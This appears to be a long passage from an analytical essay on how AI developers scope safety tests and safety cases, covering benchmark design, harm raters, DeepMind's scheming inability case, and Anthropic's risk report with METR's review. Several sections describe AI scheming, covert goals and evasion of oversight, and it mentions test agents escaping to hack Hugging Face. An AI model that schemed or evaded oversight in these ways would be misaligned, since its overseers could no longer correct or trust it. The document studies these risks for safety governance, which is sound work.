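*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) rated twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One weakness was that companies left risks out without explaining why. The developer of a text-only model, for example, might have a good reason not to test whether it can fly a drone, and could explain it in a sentence. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the developer left the risk out deliberately or overlooked it.

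### Test prompts within a risk

Two developers with the same list of risks can still test for very different things. Under the Code, signatories must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, including an appropriate number and level of detail. The developer therefore chooses most of the mix of scenarios for each risk.

Research on dialect shows that a model can do well on one test for racial prejudice and badly on another. It can do well when asked directly what it thinks of Black Americans, but badly when given a passage in African American English and asked what job the writer is likely to have. A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on how many questions of each kind are included. If a benchmark has 90 questions of the first kind and 10 of the second, a model that never fails the first and always fails the second will score 90%, but it will score 10% if the proportions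 are reversed.

What a score means also depends on who might be harmed. Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a test. Someone who wants to misuse it can keep rewording the request. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 64%. A distressed teenager who asks about self-harm may ask only once, so the relevant figure is closer to 2%. Testers who report only the 98% leave out information needed to estimate either risk.

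The Code deals with part of this problem. When signatories test for misuse, they have to be at least as good at getting dangerous answers out of the model as the people who might misuse it. They also have to test the model as they expect people to use it, for instance with the same tools. But these rules apply only to systemic risks, so a developer that has excluded discrimination from those risks doesn't have to follow them when testing for it.

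*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and argues that their makers should borrow more from established risk management. It recommends that they work out what a benchmark can and can't measure, use probabilistic measures, and connect the score to harm in the world. In the refusals example, this would mean stating who is asking, how often they can try, and what happens if they succeed. This would take longer than counting refusals, and the estimates would be uncertain. But a precise count of refusals on an arbitrary set of prompts is also an uncertain guide to harm, and the uncertainty is harder to see.

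### Whose judgement defines harm

For the four specified risks, the Code mostly relies on experts to decide whether a model's answer was harmful. It suggests that evaluators should have a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, have developed a recognised evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. This is reasonable for biological weapons, because an ordinary person can't tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. It is less obviously right for manipulation, where the reactions of the people targeted are a large part of the evidence. In an introductory recital, signatories recognise the value of involving "lay representatives of civil society", but the suggested qualifications for evaluators don't include belonging to an affected group.

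Ordinary people disagree about harm, and their disagreements follow patterns. For the *PluriHarms* dataset (January 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. They rated prompts as more harmful when the prompts involved imminent danger or tangible harm. Raters' characteristics, such as their education and experience of toxic behaviour, explained some of the disagreement, and some of these effects depended on what the prompt was about. Predictions of a person's ratings were more accurate when they were tailored to that person.

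The researchers looked for prompts on which people would disagree, so the dataset can't show how often people disagree about everyday requests. A hundred people also can't represent many small groups. But the results do show that disagreement between raters isn't just random error that averaging will remove. If people with a certain experience consistently notice a harm that others miss, the average depends on how many of them are on the panel.

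Suppose a panel of 100 has 10 members of a minority, and they read a chatbot's joke about that minority. Eight of the 10 find it harmful, and so do nine of the other 90. A tester could combine these ratings in at least three ways:

| Rule | Share who find it harmful | Verdict if more than half is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count every rater equally | 17% | Harmless |
| Count the two groups equally | 45% | Harmless |
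| Use the group with the most objections | 80% | Harmful |

The last rule, a version of maximin, protects a small group from being outvoted, but it also gives every group a veto. If supporters of a politician rated any criticism of him as harmful, a developer who followed the rule would end up with a chatbot that couldn't discuss politics. A tester can reduce this problem by asking people whether an answer would injure, threaten or degrade somebody instead of whether they object to it, though people will also disagree about what degrades somebody.

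The choice of judges can also undo an earlier decision to test for a harm. A regulator might require tests for discrimination, and a developer might write excellent prompts in several dialects. But if none of the judges speak those dialects, they may miss the insult in an answer that looks polite.

### Severe harms and scarce testing

Severity is a better reason for a short list than any of the reasons the drafters gave. Testing takes time and skilled people. The Code's drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so one team would need 80 working days to run one evaluation for each of the four specified risks. The Code gives about a dozen other examples of risks, and evaluating each of those once would bring the total to about 320 working days, or fifteen months. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. More teams could work in parallel, but they are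 hard to hire. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had wanted about 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

If some tests have to be cut, it seems right to keep those for the harms that are largest and hardest to reverse. A developer that discovers a bias in its model can release a corrected version, and courts can order compensation for some of the people affected, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. Severe harms also leave less opportunity to learn from experience, since regulators can't let several engineered pandemics happen to find out which tests would have predicted them.

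Critics of the first draft thought that this reasoning gave too much weight to speculation. In its comments, CDT (2024) objected to favouring "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* similarly warned that work on the listed categories would take resources away from better-evidenced risks. Less than two years later, agents that were supposed to stay inside a test hacked Hugging Face. Cyberattacks by AI systems outside their developers' control are no longer theoretical, and the drafters deserve credit for listing them before there was much evidence of them. The critics' broader point still holds, because the increase in hacking didn't make discrimination less common.

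The argument from severity supports giving severe risks more tests, but not leaving other risks untested. Developers usually learn more from the first few tests of a neglected risk than from the last few tests of a familiar one. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model passes them all. If they are all about biological weapons, the upper bound on the failure rate, by the rule used for self-driving cars, is about 0.3%. If the developer moves 100 of the tests to discrimination, the bound for weapons rises to about 0.33%. The bound for discrimination, which was 100% without any tests, falls to about 3%.

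On these rough figures, moving the tests is worthwhile unless a failure involving weapons is about 2,900 times as bad as a failure involving discrimination. A pandemic could well be that much worse than one unfair rejection, but it might not be that much worse than a fault that rejects people from hundreds of thousands of jobs. The severity of the weapons failure has to be compared with the total effect of the discrimination fault, which a list that sorts risks by their worst single incident leaves out.

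Severity also doesn't explain the drafters' list. In the Code, being "difficult or impossible to reverse" is only a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, while a connection to high-impact capabilities is an essential one. Concentration of power can be extremely severe, and people who seize it rarely give it back, yet it is only one of the examples that signatories have to consider. If the drafters had wanted to put the most severe and least reversible harms first, they would probably have put it at the top of the list.

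A developer could use a short list to decide which risks get the deepest tests, and still run a small test for each of the others. The Code already includes similar tests, called "lighter-touch" evaluations, which developers run between the full ones to check for changes. If a small test found a serious problem, the developer would have a reason to look further. If the developer decided not to test a risk at all, it could publish its reason in a sentence or two, which would take almost no effort and would let the people left out dispute the decision.

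## What a safety case covers and leaves out

Someone has to argue from a system's test results to a company's decision about whether to release it, and in dangerous industries this argument often takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers have since adopted it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and the new UN regulation requires manufacturers of self-driving vehicles to submit one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies.

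Whoever writes a safety case also chooses what it covers. A reader can check every step, find no mistake, and still believe the developer has shown much more than it has.

### From evidence to a top-level claim

A safety case has a top-level claim, such as "this chatbot is acceptably safe for patients". The writer breaks this claim into sub-claims that would together establish it. For the chatbot, these might be that it rarely gives dangerous answers and that nurses catch the dangerous ones in time. The writer then splits each sub-claim further or supports it with evidence, such as test results.

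The writer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the health service planted 50 dangerous answers in a trial and nurses caught 48 of them. This is good evidence of how well nurses catch dangerous answers only if the planted answers resembled real ones and the nurses were no more alert than usual. Feakins and colleagues complain that people writing AI safety cases sometimes skip this step. One published framework offers evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

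### The choices that fix the scope

The top-level claim means little until the writer has settled six things:

- the system, for example a model alone or a model with web search and other tools
- the setting in which people will use it
- the kinds of harm that count
- how severe a harm has to be to count
- the people exposed to the harm, who may not be the people using the system
- the period for which the claim is supposed to hold

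Risk managers make most of these choices at the planning stage. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call this stage a key step because it determines which impacts get attention, which stakeholders the developer consults and how much risk is acceptable. They add that developers of general-purpose systems have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

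Suppose the health service announces that its chatbot is safe for patients. The safety case is based on the chatbot's answers to 3,000 test questions about medicine doses, and doctors found no answer that would have killed a patient who followed it.

| Choice | What a patient might assume | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| System | The chatbot on the website | The model without the website's search tool |
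| Setting | Any medical question | Questions about doses |
| Harms | Any harm to health | Overdose |
| Severity | Anything that needs treatment | Death |
| People | All patients | Adults who write in the majority language |
| Period | As long as the service runs | Until the next update |

The rule for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such answers are deadly. The statistics are sound, but if one question in ten is about doses, 90% are in the majority language and 80% come from adults, and these proportions are independent, the case covers only about 7% of patients' questions. Even for those, it doesn't rule out several deadly answers a year. If the service answers 100,000 questions a year, about 7,200 are within the scope, and 0.1% of them is about seven.

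A narrow safety case can still be useful. Overdoses are a sensible concern, and nobody expects one set of tests to cover everything. It becomes a problem when the service announces the broad claim and leaves the narrow one in an appendix.

### Google DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. It applied the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its language models. A system whose goals differ from its developer's intentions is called misaligned, and DeepMind didn't try to show that Gemini was free of this fault. It argued that Gemini lacked the abilities to do severe harm even if it had it:

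1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good as the best humans at evading oversight, and would also need situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, judging by tests on related tasks.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. What it means depends on "severe harm" and on where people use the model.

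*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using methods from older safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top-level claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its structure, but had trouble working out what it covered.

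DeepMind's diagram of the argument has a broad claim at the top, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text is mostly about severe harm through scheming. A reader who sees only the diagram might think DeepMind had ruled out a terrorist using Gemini to plan an attack, or an engineer trusting its faulty code. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind meant to cover only misalignment, but they couldn't tell whether it meant to include a person misusing a model that was also scheming, or harm from ordinary mistakes.

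As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That safety case would be more ambitious and would need evidence about how well oversight works against mistakes and misuse. DeepMind also described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in the abstract, but wrote in the diagram that they "could not" cause it.

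DeepMind's wider safety framework still leaves some gaps. It covers three kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, and AI that speeds up AI research. Barrett and colleagues note that it omits combinations of the three. It also omits mistakes and the interaction of many AI systems, both of which DeepMind names as sources of risk in another paper.

### Leaving severity to society

DeepMind didn't define severe harm in the safety case. In a separate paper on its approach to safety, it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", but deliberately left the threshold open. The permanent destruction of humanity would clearly be severe, and a crash of one self-driving car would not. Between those extremes, DeepMind wrote, deciding whether a harm is severe is "the purview of society", not the company.

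This is partly right, because few people would want a company to decide how many deaths the public should tolerate. It also resembles Jeffrey's advice that scientists leave such decisions to others.

But to follow that advice, DeepMind would have had to report what the model could do at several levels of harm and let readers apply their own threshold. Instead, it reported a single conclusion about severe harm without defining "severe". A model that could cause a software failure costing $300 million, but nothing worse, can cause severe harm if the threshold is $100 million but not if it is $1 billion. A manager who relies on DeepMind's conclusion to deploy the model accepts a threshold without knowing what it is.

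The threshold matters if oversight works better against large harms than small ones. DeepMind might reply that a model that can't evade oversight can't do serious damage of any size, but its argument relies on a comparison with human employees. Ordinary oversight has mostly prevented employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, but it regularly fails to stop them from losing their companies a few million dollars. The comparison is therefore more convincing for a high threshold than for a low one, and the reader needs to know which DeepMind had in mind.

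DeepMind also settled part of the question itself. It excludes the self-driving car because people already die regularly in ordinary crashes, and it says a harm that happens regularly doesn't count as severe. That rule is a substantial value judgement, and many people would reject it. Road deaths add up to an enormous total. Under the same rule, a model that turned down thousands of job applicants because of their race would do no severe harm, since employers already discriminate regularly.

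So although DeepMind left severity to society, it made part of the value judgement about severity in a different paper and left each reader to make the rest, probably without noticing.

Barrett and colleagues couldn't review a claim about an undefined property, so they chose their own thresholds. They looked at New York's RAISE Act, which they cite as setting a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. They also looked at a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which classes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of damage as severe. They settled on a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

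These figures are value judgements too. An accident that killed 60 people would meet New York's threshold but not the reviewers'. The single-incident condition, like California's, excludes harm spread over many places. But the reviewers published the numbers and their sources, so a reader who thinks 60 deaths are severe can see which number to dispute. DeepMind could have done the same by using an official scale, which would also have respected its view that society should set the threshold.

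### What "internal deployment" might include

DeepMind said that its safety case applied to internal deployment. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that DeepMind employees might use the model, but they couldn't tell which teams would use it, what they would use it for, or who would check the results. They also couldn't tell whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

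Who is exposed to the risk depends largely on who uses the model. If a few researchers use it for experiments, its mistakes or sabotage would mostly reach other researchers first. If engineers across Google use it, it could help to change Android, Chrome, Gmail or Maps. People who had never heard of Gemini might then depend on software it had helped to write, and would be exposed to the risk without having chosen the system. Restricting use to DeepMind would not fully contain the risk, because the barriers between DeepMind's computers and the rest of Google's may be weaker than those between Google and the outside world.

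Barrett and colleagues found it just as unclear whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and the software that lets it work through a task step by step. A model that fails a stealth test without access to the company's code might do better with that access.

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers considered this too informal because DeepMind hadn't tied it to any measurable condition. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held. The case also depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve. A model that knows more about its situation and plans more creatively is a better assistant, but it is probably also better at evading oversight.

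The reviewers judged the safety case as a basis for deciding on deployment, and these criticisms are most serious if DeepMind used it that way. The reviewers couldn't establish whether it did. The company cited the case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the public summary of the model, but its safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. A research paper can reasonably leave a threshold open, but a manager would have to choose one before deciding to deploy the model based on the paper. The reviewers regard the gaps as typical of the field.

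### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more explicit about its limits. It covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section concerns models that have powerful access inside an organisation and might use it to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

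Anthropic built the misalignment section from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Much of the rest depends on that claim, because Anthropic often treats not having seen a problem as evidence that none exists. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the routes to catastrophe Anthropic considered are the ones that matter. Because this is an explicit claim, a reviewer can dispute whether the section covers the right routes. Anthropic also separately lists considerations outside the section's scope.

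Such reports can differ in scope, so anyone comparing their ratings has to check that the ratings cover the same threats. Anthropic's earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 left out threats in which people intentionally do harm. The August report includes at least one such threat, because its eighth claim is about misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks, reviewed the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, but changed no conclusions.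 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but it is much harder for them to discover that Anthropic misread its own records or that the records contain a warning sign nobody wrote up. The seventh claim is especially difficult to check from the report alone. A reviewer can think of another route to catastrophe, but needs access to Anthropic's systems to find out whether that route exists.

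The review also covered only one of the three dangers. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for about eleven months it had not run them on 133 million conversations with contractors. This was outside the scope of METR's review, though someone who heard that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report might assume that METR had looked into it.

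METR had agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a later project, in November, with much more access but on a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have to take more of this assessment on trust than they did the October review, which was published in full.

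A table like METR's is a good partial remedy. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers who have to keep evidence secret say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The public then at least knows which steps it can't check.

### Proposals for a wider scope

Some safety researchers think the usual scope is too narrow. In 2023 Zoe Porter and colleagues proposed an ethics assurance argument, which is structured like a safety case but whose top-level claim is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable. To support this claim, the writer has to argue that the system does enough good, that the remaining risks are tolerable, and that it respects people's ability to make their own choices. The writer must also argue that these benefits, risks and constraints are distributed fairly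 among everyone affected. Transparency supports all these arguments because people need information to assess them.

The fairness requirement would change the case for the self-driving cars in the invented city, where total injuries fell but more pedestrians were hurt. If the case were only about total injuries, the developer would just need to show that they fell. An ethics assurance argument would also require the developer either to explain why pedestrians should accept the arrangement or to change the cars.

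Ibrahim Habli and colleagues extended this in 2025 with the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated case connects the technical, social and ethical parts so that a reader can trace a conclusion back to its reasons. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by taking context into account and giving larger risks more scrutiny. Habli and colleagues meant it for general-purpose models as well as narrow systems.

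Somebody needs to weigh a system's effects on privacy and equity together with its risk of injuries and deaths before deployment, even if an engineer might prefer to keep the word "safety" for injuries and deaths. Suppose the health service makes its chatbot more cautious, so that it refuses any question it doesn't fully understand. Dangerous answers become rarer, but minority-language patients get far more refusals. One team could approve the safety case and another could write a report raising concerns about access, without either team deciding whether the reduction in dangerous answers justified the extra refusals.

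Feakins, Habli and colleagues want safety cases to cover more of a system's life. They object that AI researchers mostly treat a safety case as something to write after building a system, to justify deploying it. In other safety-critical industries, engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include removing dangerous material from the training data, or considering before development whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

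Under this proposal, the safety case would also cover the earlier choices of scenarios. A health service that wrote its safety case after training could report that its chatbot gets 30% of minority-language questions wrong and argue that patients can telephone instead. If it had started the case before training, it would have had to defend the mix of training data while there was still time to change it.

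### Whether anybody could check a complete case

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that nobody could check a case that covered everything. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of reviewing an argument about one kind of risk. The European Code names about sixteen risks. If each needed a similar case, one round of review for them all would take about 64 person-months. The same part-time team would need about four years to review them one after another, while DeepMind expected its case to stay valid for about four months.

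Combinations of risks make a complete safety case even harder to write. Barrett and colleagues fairly criticised DeepMind for leaving out misuse combined with misalignment. But sixteen risks form 120 pairs, and requiring a separate argument for each pair would be impractical.

A broad claim is also harder to be confident in. If a developer is 95% sure of each of sixteen sub-claims and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all sixteen are true is

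$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

So the top-level claim is more likely false than true, even though every part looks well supported. A reviewer facing hundreds of pages may also start to skim. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic way to confirm what the company already wanted to do. They think careful risk management throughout development prevents paper safety, but a longer document gives a careless company more places to hide a weak step.

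The reply about cost is largely right and a strong reason not to demand the same depth everywhere. The calculation about confidence proves less than it seems to. A developer who drops fifteen of the sixteen sub-claims can be 95% sure of the remaining one, but the system is as dangerous as before. Confidence in the broad case is only 44% because that figure includes doubts that the narrow case leaves out.

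A reviewer can check some claims about fairness, such as the claim that a chatbot gets 7% of one group's questions wrong and 10% of another's. The reviewer can't verify that this gap is acceptable, but can check whether the developer gave a reason for accepting it and whether that reason fits the numbers.

A developer could write a few deep cases for the worst risks and attach a short statement of what they leave out and why. Feakins and colleagues distrust splitting a case into parts, since decisions at one stage affect risks at another, so the statement should also name the combinations that no case covers. Writing it would take little work compared with writing sixteen full cases. The health service could replace "safe for patients" with the narrow claim about doses, and add that it has not tested the chatbot on questions about children, on questions in the minority language or with the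 search tool switched on. A mother who writes in the minority language could tell from one sentence that the case doesn't cover her, without following the argument behind it.

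## Who may legitimately choose

When a developer decides what its tests or its safety case will leave out, outsiders can ask both whether the decision was good and whether the developer had the right to make it. Suppose an engineer at the health service thinks minority-language patients deserve more attention. She quietly raises their weight in the tests from 10% to 20%, and the service adopts model B instead of model A. She may well have picked the better weight, but nobody had authorized her to choose it, and the patients had no way to find out about it. If the service's board had settled on 10% after holding public meetings, it might have made a worse choice, though with a much better right to make it.

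### Correctness, acceptance and legitimacy

Legitimacy is the standing of a person or body to make a decision that binds or affects others. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He thinks power must normally be used for good ends, in the right way, and by people who have the right to use it. He calls using power in the right way "legitimacy" and having the right to use it "authority", though in ordinary speech "legitimacy" covers both.

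Using power properly means staying within set limits, following rules that people know in advance, and answering to those who can challenge the decision or replace the person who made it. On Lazar's account, authority comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power, typically through democracy. Authorisation makes up for the inequality between those who decide and those who live with the result, and it lets a community shape its own institutions. Proper use and authority both depend on publicity, because people can't hold anybody to a standard if they can't tell whether it has been met. The engineer's purpose may have been good, but she meets none of these requirements.

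Lazar allows that a very important goal can sometimes outweigh a lack of authority. If the board had ordered her to drop chest pain from the tests, she might have been right to put it back.

Acceptance is also different from legitimacy. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook, explains in its chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that institutions need people to believe they are broadly in line with social values, because otherwise people resist, notably through the courts. This describes what institutions need in order to function, and people can hold such a belief for bad reasons. Patients won't object to the weights if they have never heard of them. Conversely, a voter can think a new tax is wrong and still recognise that parliament had the right to pass it.

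In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central challenge is to find fair principles for AI that people could endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than the true ones. By this standard, a developer who is sure that 20% is the correct weight would still have to give reasons that people with other moral views could accept.

### Developers and technical experts

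Developers have a claim to choose because they know their systems better than anyone, are responsible when the systems fail, and can change a test in an afternoon. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an essay on the balance of power between AI, states, companies and the public, adds that companies earn legitimacy through competition, contracts and accountability to shareholders. These arguments assume that knowing a system qualifies developers to decide whose errors matter most, and that competition makes companies answer to the people their systems affect.

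The assumption about competition holds best for customers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss an AI assistant that refuses on principle to buy meat. They argue that it no more coerces its user than a vegan supermarket does, if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. It might coerce her if everyone had to shop through that one assistant. But competition gives no control to a pedestrian, who can't choose the software of the car coming towards her, or to a job applicant, who can't choose the employer's model.

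Knowledge doesn't settle who may choose either. An engineer can work out how many more examples will halve an error rate, but not how much that error matters. Lazar also rejects the view that using power wisely gives someone a right to it.

Experts outside the company avoid the conflict of interest. They are also indispensable for some scenarios, such as those about biological weapons. Some philosophers would go further and let experts in ethics decide. Because these experts disagree among themselves, they could use a rule for moral uncertainty that Steingrüber and Baum describe, "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Suppose an expert is 60% confident that all errors count equally and 40% confident that the worst-served group should have priority. She scores the two chatbots out of 10 on each view:

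| | All errors equal (60%) | Priority for the worst served (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Model B | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

The rule selects B, although the expert thinks the view that favours A is more likely to be right. This is a sensible way for one person to handle her own doubts, but a majority-language patient may reasonably ask why this expert's 60% should govern his medical advice, and the rule includes no reason why it should. The rule also requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under each moral view, which is hard to justify. Experts therefore have a strong claim to predict the results of each option, but a much weaker claim to choose between them.

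### Legislatures and regulators

Citizens authorise legislators by electing them, can later remove them, and have equal votes. A law also protects people who never bought the product. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI increasingly shapes what Rawls called the basic structure of society, and that systems used there must meet a standard of public justification.

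Philosophers of science have reached a similar position by asking whose values scientists should use when the evidence doesn't settle a question. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Democratic Values* (2021), argues that they should generally use the values of the public or its representatives rather than their own. He thinks that disclosing their own values doesn't by itself give people with different values a reason to trust the result. By the same reasoning, the engineer should ask what weight the public would support, even if she disagrees with it.

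Existing law is one source of guidance for choosing situations. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI researchers have generally overlooked law as a source of knowledge about how AI systems should act. Equality law, for example, already protects certain groups, so a tester can start with a list of those groups that has some democratic authority.

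The main objection is that legislators seldom decide anything as specific as a weight. A statute may forbid discrimination without specifying how many test questions should be in Swahili. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the general point that a set of principles leaves many cases undecided, so somebody has to interpret it. Legislators usually delegate that interpretation to regulators, who may delegate it again. The link to the voters weakens at each step, as the legislators who protested about the drafting of the EU Code found. Consultations, such as the British one on self-driving vehicles, can partly repair the link.

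National borders are a further problem. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, separate the question of who should have a say from that of what needs controlling. Californian voters can authorise rules for Californian companies, but patients in Nairobi who use those companies' models have no vote there. Kenya's parliament can regulate what companies sell in Kenya. It has less influence over the mixture of training data that a company chose in San Francisco a year earlier.

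### The people most exposed to error

A majority can also outvote the people who suffer most from a system's mistakes. In an election about the health service's chatbot, minority-language patients would cast roughly 10% of the votes but, with model A, experience almost half of the errors. One argument for giving such people a larger say is that having more at stake gives them a stronger claim. Another is that they notice things other people miss. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) describe a method for anticipating harms that collects judgements from a language model and a varied group of people, including laypeople, partly because relying on experts may narrow the range of harms discussed. They focus particularly on "passive stakeholders", such as hiring candidates, whom a system can seriously affect even though they had no part in building or running it.

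Being exposed to an error doesn't make someone a fair judge of how to trade it against other people's errors. Minority-language patients would gain from almost any increase in the weight given to their cases, however much it harmed the majority. It may also be unclear who is most exposed. A deaf patient who writes in the majority language might have the worst results, and a spokesman for the minority might represent only its older members. So exposure is a strong reason to let people raise scenarios, see the results and demand an answer, but a weaker reason to let them set all the weights.

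In practice, people in this position are more often heard than given any power. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours, and Waymo could refuse. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use participation to make a project look fair while giving people little in return for their time and knowledge. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from consultation and from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. A patient who spends an evening describing chatbot failures has been consulted, but she hasn't shared in the decision if the service can ignore everything she said without explaining why.

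### Randomly selected citizens

A citizens' panel is meant to combine equality with careful thought. Organisers draw members by lot, so that everyone has the same chance of serving, and give them time to question experts and each other. The members don't need to win re-election or protect a company's profits. Supporters of such panels assume that an equal chance of serving is a fair substitute for a vote, and that ordinary people can reach good judgements once they have the facts.

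Some defenders of democracy support the claim about good judgement with Condorcet's jury theorem. If $n$ people vote independently on a question with two answers, $n$ is odd, and each person is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, when each person is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. When each is right only 45% of the time, those figures fall to 16% and 0.1%. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold in real life, and that it also applies to groups of experts. A majority of eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time would be right 92% of the time, more often than the 101 people in the first example. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer,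 which people who favour democracy because of moral uncertainty may not want to accept.

Panels can easily miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places, but then they have to decide which groups deserve one. The more basic objection is that nobody elected the panel and nobody can vote it out. A legislature can lend a panel authority by setting it up and promising to answer its recommendations, but a panel that a company sets up has only as much power as the company gives it.

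### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have tried cheaper methods. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, in which about 1,000 American adults helped write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. For each request in a database, a grading model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution, and the experiment tested whether the public could write another.

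Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain the design in a fuller paper with the same title. The 1,002 participants voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

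A program then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers ranked each statement $s$ by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects a group from being outvoted. Suppose nine-tenths of the participants are in group 1. If 95% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 agree with a statement, it has 92.5% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.67. A statement with 86% agreement in both groups has less support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the less popular statement would have qualified. This method doesn't protect a minority too small for the program to identify as a group.

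The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each. The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in one test, especially disability.

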